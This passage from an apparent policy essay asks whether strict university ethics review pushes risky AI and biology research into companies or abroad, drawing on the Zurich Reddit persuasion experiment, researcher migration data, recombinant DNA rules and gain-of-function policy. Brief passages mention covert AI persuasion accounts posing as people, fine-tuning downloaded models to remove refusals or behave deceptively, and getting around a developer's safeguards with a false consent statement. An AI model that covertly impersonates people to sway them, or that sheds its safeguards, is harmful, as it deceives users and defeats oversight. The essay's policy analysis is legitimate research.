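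A model can answer an old post without the poster ever seeing the reply, which removes nearly all the risk to members. But the poster then cannot award a delta, so someone else has to judge whether the argument is persuasive. A developer can use these ratings to compare a new model with an older one or with the human replies to the same post. The ratings cannot show whether the poster would have changed their mind, how a longer exchange would have gone, or whether Reddit would have caught the account.

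### Experiments with consenting participants

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three online experiments with 76,977 people who had agreed to take part, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Committees at Oxford, MIT and the UK government's AI Security Institute approved the work. Long conversations full of information changed opinions most.

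Researchers can obtain consent without revealing everything. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), participants agreed to hold text conversations but did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. The central deception on Reddit also concealed this. Tadepalli's summary in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026) reports that over nearly 20,000 conversations, AI moved people's views about five points more than elite debaters and professional canvassers did.

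Researchers can even study lies this way. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a model that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Models that were allowed to lie could substantially raise belief in the theory as well as lower it. Later corrections reversed the rise. Researchers can deliver corrections much more easily to people who have signed up for a study than to strangers on a forum.

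These studies don't fully answer the Zurich team, because the participants had agreed to discuss a set topic. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came closer to ordinary life. They built a chatbot and, for four weeks, paid people to use it for set tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups and let them choose their own topics. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot slipped in arguments against each user's existing view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unaltered chatbot, and one of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

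Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, those effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. The chatbot rarely had a chance to bring up basic income, and 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it do so. This only partly explains the small effect, since the estimated effect on people who did see a mention was still just 0.068. A passing remark in a conversation about something else seems much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

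All of these participants had given informed consent. Velez and colleagues had warned them that they might encounter persuasive information, without revealing the topic or who would receive it, and the review boards at Yale and Columbia judged the study exempt. But the team invited almost 5 million registered voters and enrolled only 4,423, fewer than one in 1,000, and the warning may have made some of them more skeptical. Participants also knew they were using a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show how they would have responded to a bot posing as a rape survivor.

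The small covert effect does not contradict the Zurich result. Every discussion on r/ChangeMyView begins with an invitation to argue, so a reply there is more like the openly persuasive conversation than the chatbot's asides. But the small covert effect does make the Zurich deltas weaker evidence for the claim in the team's summary that such bots could help orchestrate election interference.

### Whether tighter review moved the research

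There is no sign that the stricter review promised at Zurich pushed persuasion research into companies. OpenAI had already run its tests when the experiment came to light. Stricter review does not explain the later consented studies either. The Zurich team had justified its covert design by criticizing earlier research for relying on controlled settings and participants who knew they were being observed, so consent was already normal in the field. The later experiments also came largely from universities that are not subject to Zurich's rules.

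The Zurich project stopped only after the team had collected its data, more likely because of public anger and a legal threat than because of anything the committee did. Finding out what the stricter process has changed would require the committee's records of how many online experiments researchers proposed before and after 2025, and how many they then redesigned, dropped or took elsewhere.

The case is more informative about what researchers would have lost from a binding refusal in 2024. They have since learned a good deal about AI persuasion from people who agreed to take part, including people who did not know whether they were talking to a machine, so a refusal would mainly have deprived them of evidence on whether false identities go unnoticed and win trust in a public forum. They might be able to get some of that evidence with permission. A forum's members could agree in advance that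 AI accounts might appear at some unannounced time in the following year, which would make them warier but would not reveal which accounts to distrust. The moderators of r/ChangeMyView would probably object to bots on any terms, but they told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them first.

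## The move of AI researchers from universities to companies

Companies are already hiring AI researchers away from the universities that might make their review stricter. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of AI researchers in the United States working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. Strict review can push research out of universities more easily under these conditions, since a researcher who objects to a committee's decision may already have a better-paid offer. The effect is also harder to detect, because many of the researchers who leave would have left under any rules.

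### How economists followed 42,000 researchers

Most earlier studies tracked researchers through the affiliations printed on their papers. This misses people who stop publishing, as many do after joining a company. Akcigit and colleagues used job records instead. They took authors from a large database of scientific publications and counted them as AI researchers if they had published more in AI or a neighboring field, such as computer vision or data science, than in any other. For each author, they searched government records for people of the same name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. This often produced several candidates, so they looked for the one who had held a job at that institution within two years of the paper's publication.

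The job records come from state unemployment insurance systems and cover more than 95% of private employment. They show each person's employer and pay in each quarter. The economists matched 63% of paper-author pairs to these records. The match rate was stable over the years, so changes in matching probably did not create the trend.

The paper defines industry as every employer outside higher education, including hospitals. Hospitals often have IRBs, and the paper notes that researchers over 45 who left academia tended to go into health care, so the 68% figure overstates the share of AI researchers who work in unreviewed settings. But the study also misses company researchers who have never published, because its data include people only once they have published a paper.

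The share of academic AI researchers leaving universities each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and into the early 2020s. About 70% of those who left remained in industry over the next five years. Young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave, according to *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025).

Many others never take an academic job. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses online career profiles to trace the job histories of about 150,000 people around the world who had published computer science conference papers. Three years after finishing their PhDs, 61% of the 2005 graduates were working in academia, compared with 47% of the 2020 graduates. Between those two classes, the share in tenure-track posts fell from 26% to 15%, and the share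 at six of the largest technology companies (Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM) rose from 5% to 11%.

Displacement concerns projects, but these studies count people, so their figures would not give a leakage rate even if review had caused every career move. A new graduate who goes straight to Google may have no university project to take along, while a professor who leaves may hand several projects to colleagues who stay.

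### Pay, computing power and data

The evidence on pay is the most detailed. In 2001, an AI researcher at the 99th percentile of earnings made about $595,000 a year in industry and $301,000 in academia, in 2015 dollars. By 2021, the figures were about $1.9 million and $392,000, so the gap had grown fivefold, to roughly $1.5 million. Few researchers earn that much, but lower-paid ones also gain from moving to industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that AI researchers who made the move ended up earning 63% more than similar researchers who moved between universities. Among scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%.

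These data end before the hiring boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) mentioned reports that Meta was offering some experienced researchers seven- and eight-figure salaries.

Pay and departures could rise together without one causing the other. To isolate companies' demand for researchers, Miserocchi and colleagues used data from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference that publishes the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts, along with the referees' ratings. The economists compared accepted and rejected authors among about 18,000 people who first submitted a paper between 2017 and 2020. Accepted authors had better papers and stronger careers to begin with, so the economists gave more weight to rejected authors with similar ratings and job histories.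 Acceptance depends partly on luck for papers with middling ratings. In an experiment at another leading conference, a second editor rejected 60% of the papers that the first had accepted.

An accepted paper raised an author's chance of moving to one of the six companies by about 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points over the following two. The effect was largest for students and postdocs, at 9.4 points after three years. Conference acceptance does not change how strict a university's ethics committee is, so review cannot explain these moves. The comparison shows that companies can draw researchers away without any change in review, but it does not measure how much of the whole migration comes from companies' recruiting.

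Computing power and data are harder to separate from pay as reasons for moving, because the same companies offer all three. Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues (2021), in *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)*, found that academics working on deep learning, which needs a lot of computing power and data, were more likely to move to industry. But they had no salary data, and acknowledged that they could not easily tell researchers who wanted more money from those who wanted better equipment.

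In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Models built on it improve as developers add data and computing power. After its publication, the share of academic AI researchers under 40 who left each year for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share who left for other employers stayed at 2.6%. Akcigit and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and hardware that the big companies already had. The gap in equipment has since become very large. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together spent $380 billion on building AI tools in 2025, according to *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026).

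In two surveys, AI researchers gave computing power less weight than several other factors. For *Career Preferences of AI Talent*, Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot (2020) surveyed 254 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at top American universities. The respondents cared most about room to grow, good colleagues, interesting technical problems and freedom to pursue their own research interests. Salary ranked in the middle, and access to computing power and data ranked near the bottom. In *Resource Democratization*, a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, respondents worried more about finding talent and data than about computing power, and academics differed little from people in industry.

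Neither result is conclusive. Only 11% of the people Aiken and colleagues contacted replied. They replied around the end of 2019, when doctoral students could train a competitive language model on university machines more easily than they can now. People may also understate how much money matters to them.

It is unclear how much the outflow has harmed universities. In *AI Faculty Shortages*, CSET, the Georgetown University research center that ran the survey of doctorates, found little support in the available data for the common explanation that universities lack AI teachers because experts prefer better-paid and less restrictive jobs in industry. The Census figures are compatible with this finding, since only 3.4% of academic AI researchers leave each year.

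### Whether ethics review drives anyone out

No published survey or interview appears to record an AI researcher naming ethics review as a reason for leaving a university. The closest evidence is *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), which asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics what had held them back from research on people. On a scale from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact), complying with ethics requirements averaged 1.0, compared with 2.6 for lack of time and 2.3 for lack of funding.

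That low score needs two qualifications. Researchers with technical backgrounds, who would do most of the work on dangerous capabilities that a university might want to review, rated ethics compliance at 1.6, while researchers on AI's social effects rated it at 0.67. Review may also account for some of the lost time, since one of the 17 researchers Bo and colleagues interviewed complained that waiting for ethics approval could break up a project.

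In one case from the interviews, ethics review drew research *toward* universities. Companies and non-profits often have no formal ethics review, and Bo and colleagues report that this makes it harder for their staff to study people, especially in high-risk research. A policy manager at one non-profit therefore pays for student fellowships at universities, where ethical oversight already exists. Access to that oversight would be worth much less if the review committee took a year to answer or usually refused.

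AI researchers do not seem hostile to review in principle. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of machine learning researchers, found that a strong majority thought institutions should check work for potential harms before publication. But this check happens after the experiment, so a researcher could support it and still resent a committee that can forbid the experiment.

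The absence of complaints is weak evidence about how researchers would react to strict review, because IRBs do not examine most AI research and few researchers have had a model-training project refused. Aiken and colleagues did not ask respondents to rate ethics review as a job factor. Bo and colleagues asked about obstacles to studying people, and about 70% of their respondents still worked in academia. Neither team asked respondents what they would do if a committee could stop them from training a model to attack software.

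AI researchers who have stayed in academia despite offers of much higher pay must value something about university life, and they may put up with a good deal of review paperwork to keep it. But freedom to choose their own research is one of the main things that attracts them to academia, according to Aiken and colleagues, and a committee that often refuses projects would take some of that freedom away. Delays alone would probably drive out few people, but repeated refusals, which would fall mainly on researchers doing the riskiest work, could drive out more.

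Even a substantial effect of strict review could be hard to see in employment records. At the latest departure rate, about 34 of every 1,000 academic AI researchers leave each year. If strict review drove out ten more, departures would rise by 29%, to 44. But the departure rate rose by 55% over roughly a decade without any such policy, so a simple comparison of the years before and after the policy would provide little evidence of its effect.

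Research can also move to a company while the researcher stays at the university, as in the Facebook study. Akcigit and colleagues found that 9.9% of academic AI researchers held more than one job between 2001 and 2016, and 11.5% between 2017 and 2021. The true shares are probably higher, because the job records leave out most consulting fees. A professor with a part-time post at a company might be able to run an experiment there that university review had refused, and a count of researchers leaving universities would not include that project.

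### What happens to the research after a move

Researchers who join companies publish much less. Akcigit and colleagues compared people who left academia for industry with people of the same age and field who moved between universities at the same time. This comparison makes sense because people who stay put may differ in ambition or may have had no other offers. Three years after the move, the group in industry was producing almost two-thirds fewer papers a year than if its output had followed the same path as the other group's. Its patents rose by 530%, but from a low base. A researcher's chance of obtaining any patent in a given year rose by only 6 percentage points.

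Miserocchi and colleagues found a similar drop when they compared people who joined the six big companies with people who took tenure-track jobs. After five years, the company researchers were publishing 46% fewer AI papers than the academics and about 65% fewer papers in the rest of computer science. The economists calculated that the public literature therefore loses about 1,050 AI papers and 1,978 other computer science papers a year.

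They urge caution about that estimate. Researchers who hope for a company job may publish unusually often just before they get one. In that case, some of the later drop would have happened anyway, and the estimate is too high. If their output would have kept climbing at a university, the estimate is too low. It also covers only the six companies, which leaves out OpenAI, Anthropic and all others.

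The studies disagree about the quality of the papers researchers still publish after moving to industry. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after the move. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who joined the big companies became more likely to write AI papers in the top tenth by citations, and less likely to write such papers in other areas. Companies may hold back routine work and release a few papers that attract a lot of attention.

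If a hazardous research project publishes less after moving to a company, its risk could rise or fall. Suppose a researcher discovers a cheap way to remove the safeguards from a language model. If she publishes it from a university, attackers can copy the method, but every developer can start working on a defense. If she finds it at a company that quietly repairs its own model, fewer attackers learn of it, but other companies' models stay vulnerable. If the company does nothing, its users face a danger that no outsider knows about.

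### Why industry's share of models is not its share of risk

Companies account for an even larger share of important AI models than of the workforce. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, counted 95 notable models released in 2025. Companies made 87 of them, or 91.6%. Universities made one on their own and five with companies, and other organizations made the other two. Developers also disclose less and less about how they build these systems. They withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as how much data they used for several of their largest models.

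Coverage is the share of a field's total risk that arises where review applies. For review at universities, it would be about 1% of the risk from AI research by one measure of universities' role, but other measures give very different answers. The table below applies each measure to the earlier invented example of effective review, which cut the risk from university projects by 24%.

| Measure used in place of risk | Universities' share | Resulting cut in the field's risk |
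|---|---|---|
| AI papers, US, around 2019 | 68% | 16% |
| AI researchers, US, 2019 | 32% | 7.7% |
| AI patents, US, around 2019 | 5% | 1.2% |
| Notable AI models, worldwide, 2025 | 1% | 0.25% |

The first three rows use the shares that Akcigit and colleagues report, and the last uses Stanford HAI's count. The same policy looks either useful or almost pointless, depending on the measure.

None of these figures measures how dangerous the research is. Epoch AI, a research group, compiles the list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, are historically important or are widely cited. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. The list counts a harmless model the same as one that can break into computer networks, and it omits hazardous projects that never produce a notable model, such as a new method of defeating safeguards. A small university group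 might publish such a method, and it might work on dozens of company models.

Paper counts are a weak measure of risky AI research, because most AI papers pose little danger and companies may never publish their riskiest experiments. Public lists of models also omit unreleased models, which can be dangerous even while only the developer's staff can use them.

Coverage probably varies greatly by type of risk. Universities' share must be close to zero for dangers that appear only in the largest and newest models, because universities cannot afford to train such models, but it could be well above 1% for attack methods that work on small models.

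Many projects also involve both universities and companies. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined more than 9,000 AI papers with public code and found that purely academic teams still wrote most of them. Company researchers appeared mainly in mixed teams with academics. A university can require its own researchers on a mixed team to get approval, but if the experiment runs on the company's computers, the company may be able to finish it without them.

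### Which risky experiments universities can still run

A university laboratory can do hazardous work without training a large model from scratch. Some developers release a model's weights, the numerical values it learned in training, for anyone to download. According to Stanford HAI, such unrestricted release was the second most common way to make notable models available in 2025. A laboratory with modest equipment can train such a model further for a small fraction of the original cost. It could teach the model to exploit software flaws, remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, or make it behave deceptively to test methods of detecting deception.

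Other models stay on the developer's computers, and users pay to send them requests. This was the most common arrangement in 2025, used for 45 of the 95 models. A university team can connect a rented model to other software and let it act on its own, or use it to argue with thousands of strangers. The Zurich researchers ran their Reddit experiment without building a new language model.

University review matters more for downloaded models than for rented ones. A company that rents out a model can watch for misuse, refuse requests and close accounts, though the Zurich team's false statement about consent shows how a user might get around some of these safeguards. Once a laboratory has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can do very little. If the laboratory's experiment involves no human subjects or other regulated activity, a committee that the university sets up to review such work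 may be the only body outside the laboratory that examines it.

Universities cannot experiment on the most capable models before their release unless a developer grants access. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities cannot compete with companies at the frontier of AI and should concentrate on judging the quality of research and acting as a counterweight to private interests. Some of that work is hazardous, because testing a model's safeguards means trying to break them. If strict review led academics to give up such tests, companies would still release their models, but fewer independent people would be looking for faults in them.

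## Genetic engineering rules that bound only publicly funded laboratories

A university that restricted hazardous AI experiments would be trying to protect the public, whereas an IRB mainly protects the people in a study. American biologists took on a similar task in the 1970s, when some feared that genetically altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, wrote safety rules for the work, but the rules bound only researchers it funded. Teams at two universities and a new company were soon racing to make human insulin, and each dealt with the rules differently.

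### The 1974 moratorium and the 1976 guidelines

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A bacterium that receives a human gene this way copies the gene whenever it divides, and may also make the protein that the gene encodes.

Yi (2025) traced the safety controversy to a summer course in 1971 in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. Janet Mertz, a doctoral student at Stanford, told the class that she planned to put genes from a tumor virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who ran the course, feared that escaped bacteria might spread a cancer-causing gene. He urged her supervisor, Paul Berg, to stop the experiment, and Mertz dropped it. Berg initially saw no real danger, but in July 1974 he and other leading biologists publicly asked their colleagues to postpone certain kinds of recombinant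 DNA experiments. Scientists met at Asilomar, in California, in February 1975 to discuss safety rules, and NIH issued its guidelines in June 1976.

The guidelines matched the precautions to the supposed danger of each experiment. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, a history of the insulin race, described a scale of laboratories from P1, which needed little more than ordinary good practice, to P4, the equivalent of a military germ warfare laboratory. Researchers who worked with the rat insulin gene had to change their clothes, contain the laboratory's air and monitor its waste. Those who worked with natural human genes needed a P4 laboratory. An NIH committee also had to certify the DNA molecules used to carry genes into bacteria. The guidelines banned some experiments for the time being, including the deliberate release of altered organisms.

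### Why the rules did not bind companies

NIH could withhold grants, but it had no general power to regulate laboratories. Its *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (1976) therefore described the guidelines as governing NIH-supported research. In March 1977, a federal committee recommended legislation, but Congress was divided and passed nothing.

According to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*, NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, worried that local and national lawmakers would stifle research with conflicting or inflexible restrictions based more on fear than on evidence. He preferred guidelines to legislation, expecting scientists to follow them out of professional duty and to avoid losing their grants. NIH could also revise guidelines much faster than Congress could amend a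 law.

The rules covered most genetic engineering research in 1976 because companies did little of it. That share fell as biotechnology companies grew. Similar rules for AI would cover less of the research from the start, because companies already employ most of the researchers.

### The race to make human insulin

People with diabetes then relied on insulin from slaughtered animals. Eli Lilly, the main American producer, signed contracts with competing teams that hoped to make human insulin in bacteria, according to Genentech, the company that succeeded first.

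William Rutter and Howard Goodman's team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) made the first big advance in early 1977, when it put the rat insulin gene into bacteria. In its first attempt, that January, the team broke the rules by using a carrier molecule that the NIH committee had approved but not yet certified. Stern reports that Rutter stopped the work when he learned of the violation but did not officially disclose it to NIH. The team repeated the experiment with a certified carrier and published the repeat experiment without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* revealed the breach months later.

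Yi cites the episode as a reason to doubt that anyone effectively regulated the race. The first carrier was probably not dangerous, since the committee had already approved it, and the violation may have been an honest mistake. The silence afterward is more worrying because NIH depended heavily on scientists to report their own violations.

The UCSF biochemist Herbert Boyer and the venture capitalist Robert Swanson founded Genentech in 1976, shortly before NIH announced the guidelines. Its team built the insulin gene from chemicals instead of copying it from human cells. The guidelines did not cover cloning with synthetic DNA, according to Stern, so the researchers needed only minimal precautions and could work in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco. In 1978, they became the first to produce human insulin in bacteria.

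Yi argues that Genentech chose synthetic genes to avoid the NIH rules, but Stern's history suggests other reasons as well. Arthur Riggs and Keiichi Itakura, who led the gene synthesis at a California hospital, had worked on synthetic genes before Genentech paid them to. Natural genes could teach biologists more, but a company that only wanted insulin didn't need the extra knowledge. The two men also asked NIH to fund their first project for Genentech, and NIH turned them down because it saw too little practical use for the work, so safety rules did not drive them to private money.

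Genentech's use of synthetic DNA may have mattered more than its status as a private company. Boyer's university laboratory did part of the early work, and the university could hardly ignore the guidelines because it depended on NIH grants. The guidelines' exclusion of synthetic DNA helped the team both there and in the warehouse.

Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard worked with natural genes. The Harvard Crimson (1978) reported that the group had spent about a year in a P3 laboratory at nearby MIT while Harvard finished building its own. The group needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human insulin gene, but nearly all of those in America belonged to the military and rarely admitted outsiders. Gilbert recalls in the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert* that he flew to England with his students and "a laboratory in a kit". They worked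 for a month at Porton Down, the British germ warfare establishment, where they showered on the way in and out and kept gas masks within reach. They failed to make insulin, which The Harvard Crimson blamed on contaminated equipment.

Axel Ullrich of the UCSF team went to an Eli Lilly site in France; the company was by then funding his work. Stern describes the French containment rules as slightly more lax. Ullrich failed too, partly because his materials became contaminated on the journey.

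### Moving to obey a rule and moving to escape it

Gilbert's own account and Stern's history indicate that he went to Porton Down in Britain for the stricter containment that American rules demanded and Harvard lacked. The student newspaper had reported in October 1978 that the Harvard team could do its experiment only in Britain because the regulations there were less stringent, which would make the trip an escape from American rules. The relative risk of the experiment was probably below 1 once Gilbert arrived, although he had also taken his research materials across the Atlantic by plane, which he says airlines would not allow today.

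A useful test is whether the regulator at home would have accepted the experiment as the researcher conducted it abroad. NIH would presumably have accepted the precautions at Porton Down but might have objected to those in France. A simple count of the projects that left American universities in 1978 would not distinguish the two trips. Ullrich's case also shows how a sponsor with laboratories in several countries can choose among their rules, which an individual professor usually cannot afford to do.

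Genentech is harder to classify. Its response was closest to a redesign, because it changed its method, and the new method may have been safer. Material from human cells could carry an unnoticed virus along with the gene, whereas a synthetic gene contains only the sequence its makers chose. But a warehouse with minimal precautions offered little protection if the altered bacteria turned out to be dangerous. The exemption was sensible if NIH was worried about stray genes from human tissue, but it was a loophole if NIH was worried about gut bacteria that produce human hormones, because Genentech's bacteria posed much the same danger as Gilbert's would have.

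### Why companies followed rules that did not bind them

Many companies voluntarily sent NIH information about their recombinant DNA work and sought its approval. NIH came to treat this as a regular part of the system, and the guidelines in the Federal Register (1994) include a section on voluntary compliance.

In some places the companies had little choice, because several states and cities passed their own rules. In 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, applied the NIH guidelines to all recombinant DNA research in the city, whoever paid for it. Elsewhere, companies had to consider lawsuits. If an escaped organism made people ill, a company that had ignored the only national safety standard would have struggled to convince a jury that it had been careful.

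Investors also had reason to worry. Stern points out that a small start-up depends on a few projects and goes bankrupt if they fail. An accident that led a city to close one laboratory could have put Genentech out of business, while a large university would have survived. While Congress was considering legislation, companies could also hope that good behavior would convince it that no law was needed.

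Eli Lilly also needed the FDA's permission to sell insulin, so it could not risk alienating the government. Irving Johnson, who led research at the company, wrote in *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (1983) that the project began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale or commercial work, and described the steps the company took to win acceptance for it.

It is hard to tell which of these pressures mattered most. *Self-Regulation of Science* (Baskin, Gatter and colleagues, 2016) uses the history of the first guidelines to argue that scientists can regulate themselves. The companies' record supports a narrower claim, because they cooperated while lawmakers were threatening stricter rules and NIH was making its own easier to follow. A company that expects no legislation and has no product to submit to a regulator would have much less reason to cooperate.

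### How NIH relaxed the guidelines

NIH made a major revision to the guidelines in December 1978. That month it also added 14 members to its advisory committee, six of whom were not biologists, so researchers with an interest in looser rules were no longer the only people in the discussion. NIH then changed the guidelines about every three months and paid for experiments to assess the risks. One of the largest changes came in January 1980, when NIH lowered the containment requirements for many experiments with a laboratory strain of *E. coli* used in about 80% of all studies (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

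Johnson described NIH steadily relaxing its rules as scientists gained experience with the technique. This removed much of the reason to take experiments elsewhere. If NIH had relaxed the requirements for human genes two years sooner, Gilbert could have done his experiment in Massachusetts. Fredrickson's preference for guidelines over a law looks wise in this respect, since Congress would probably have taken much longer to loosen a statute. But guidelines that were easy to revise also carried a risk, because an agency that funds research could relax its rules to please the researchers.

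The insulin race is a poor guide to the harm that displacement can do, because the early fears proved exaggerated and even a careless laboratory in 1978 would probably have hurt nobody. Displacement could do more harm when researchers work with organisms that already cause deadly disease.

### The same gap in pathogen research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily, cause worse disease or infect new species. They hope to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, but an accident could start an outbreak. In October 2014, the US government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses, and asked researchers with other funding to pause voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a system to review the riskiest grant proposals before funding them. Scientists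 who could find private money remained free to continue, as they had under the limits on stem cell funding from 2001 to 2009.

President Trump imposed a broader suspension in May 2025 through an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*. The order required agencies to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at home until a new policy was ready, and to end funding for such work in "countries of concern", such as China, and in any other country without adequate oversight. Future grant recipients would also have to certify that they did not take part in or fund risky foreign research that violated the order.

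These provisions target one type of displacement, in which American money supports dangerous work in places with weaker rules. They cannot prevent a foreign laboratory from continuing the work with its own government's money. If it does, American officials can no longer make safety a condition of the grant.

The order also addressed research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The order gave the White House science office 180 days to develop and implement a strategy to "govern, limit, and track" such research, and to propose legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers. That deadline passed in early November 2025.

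### Where the strategy for private research stands

As of early December 2026, the government appears to have published no such strategy. The United States Government (2026) issued its policy for federally funded research in July, more than ten months late, and did not close the gap for privately funded research. The government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function research by American entities would require further legislation. An interagency working group is to "explore" measures for privately funded work.

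The new policy bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of achieving, any of seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or recreating an extinct one. A project that might meet this definition must go to a new independent board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. A researcher or institution that violates the policy can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even to design new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern.

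The rules for privately funded research depend on where a scientist works. A university that receives federal life sciences funds must identify any gain-of-function research that others pay for and report it to the government every year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop it. A company that receives no federal funds is "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. If it declines, it may find it harder to win federal grants or contracts later, but this doesn't affect a company that doesn't want them.

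Huxiu, a Chinese news site, reported in September 2026 that Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long called for stricter oversight, nonetheless thought the policy's vague wording could make it too permissive or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, said the policy was meant to chill all research on infectious disease. Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work.

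The government has since repeated the pattern with synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous pathogen. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a White House policy of November 2026. The policy will require recipients of federal life sciences money to buy only from suppliers that screen every order of at least 50 DNA letters. Privately funded buyers can still use suppliers that don't screen. NTI notes that suppliers with both kinds of customer may voluntarily screen everyone. The rule would then also protect against some private buyers. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the rest of the market.

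NIH is also rewriting the rules that began with the 1976 guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend them from recombinant DNA to all biological hazards and reduce administrative requirements for low-risk work. The new rules would still apply only to institutions that NIH supports, as a condition of their grants, according to the agency's comparison of the old and new rules (NIH, 2026).

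### Whether pathogen research has moved

There appears to be no public count of gain-of-function projects that continued abroad or with private money after the 2014 pause or the 2025 order. Such research may be harder to move than the insulin work was, because high-containment laboratories are expensive to build and run, and few investors would pay for an experiment that makes a virus more dangerous without producing anything to sell. But tuberculosis drugs and vaccines do have a market, so a company could take over some of the tuberculosis research.

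The projects the government suspended in 2025 would make a good test. Forty remained suspended under the July policy, according to Huxiu, and about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. An investigator could ask each team whether it abandoned the work, redesigned it, or found another sponsor or country. The answers would give a leakage rate, and comparing the laboratories would give some idea of the relative risk.

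The annual reports from universities should eventually reveal some projects that switch to private money without leaving campus. The government will treat these reports as confidential business information where appropriate, so the public may not see the details. A scientist who takes a project to a company with no federal funding will not appear in them.

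## Ethics dumping: clinical research exported to poorer countries

A high-containment laboratory is expensive to rebuild abroad, but a clinical trial mainly needs clinics and patients, and poorer countries have many untreated patients. Running a trial there can cost as much as 90% less, according to Marouf and Esplin's *Setting a Minimum Standard of Care in Clinical Trials* (2015). Some of the trials that rich countries fund there are ethics dumping, because a committee at home would probably have refused them.

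### What the term covers

The European Commission introduced the term "ethics dumping" in connection with Horizon 2020, the EU's research funding program. Some accounts date the term to 2013, while *Ethics Dumping* (Schroeder, Chatfield and colleagues, 2021) gives 2014. The word "dumping" comes from trade, where it means selling goods abroad for less than they cost at home (Novoa-Heckel, Bernabe and Linares, 2017, *Exportation of unethical practices to low and middle income countries*).

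The ethicist Doris Schroeder, in *What is ethics dumping?*, applies the term to very different kinds of conduct. Some researchers go abroad to escape a rule. In 2013, the British press reported that a neuroscientist from a British university had moved experiments on wild-caught primates to Nairobi, and that he acknowledged Britain would not have allowed them. Other researchers apply a lower standard abroad because they believe the study will help poor people. Still others do harm through ignorance. A team that published genomes of the San people of southern Africa in 2010 had the individuals' consent but not the community's, and San leaders found some of the conclusions insulting.

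Only the primate experiments are a case of displacement, in which researchers move work abroad because of a rule at home. The geneticists went to Namibia because the San live there, and they would have gone even if the rules in their own countries had been looser.

### How Schroeder and colleagues sorted 28 cases

While drafting a code of conduct, Schroeder and colleagues collected cases of ethics dumping through consultations, professional contacts and an open competition. Each case had to involve a partner from a rich country and an activity that the partner's own country would prohibit, severely restrict or consider unethical. The activity also had to have harmed or exploited people, institutions, animals or the environment. Half of the 28 cases came from a book and half from a workshop in Mumbai. Two members of the group sorted the cases separately, then worked together until they agreed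 on six categories.

| Category | What the researchers did | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Double standards | Did abroad what their own country would restrict or condemn | 7 |
| Unfair benefits or burdens | Kept the gains or left the risks to the poorer side | 6 |
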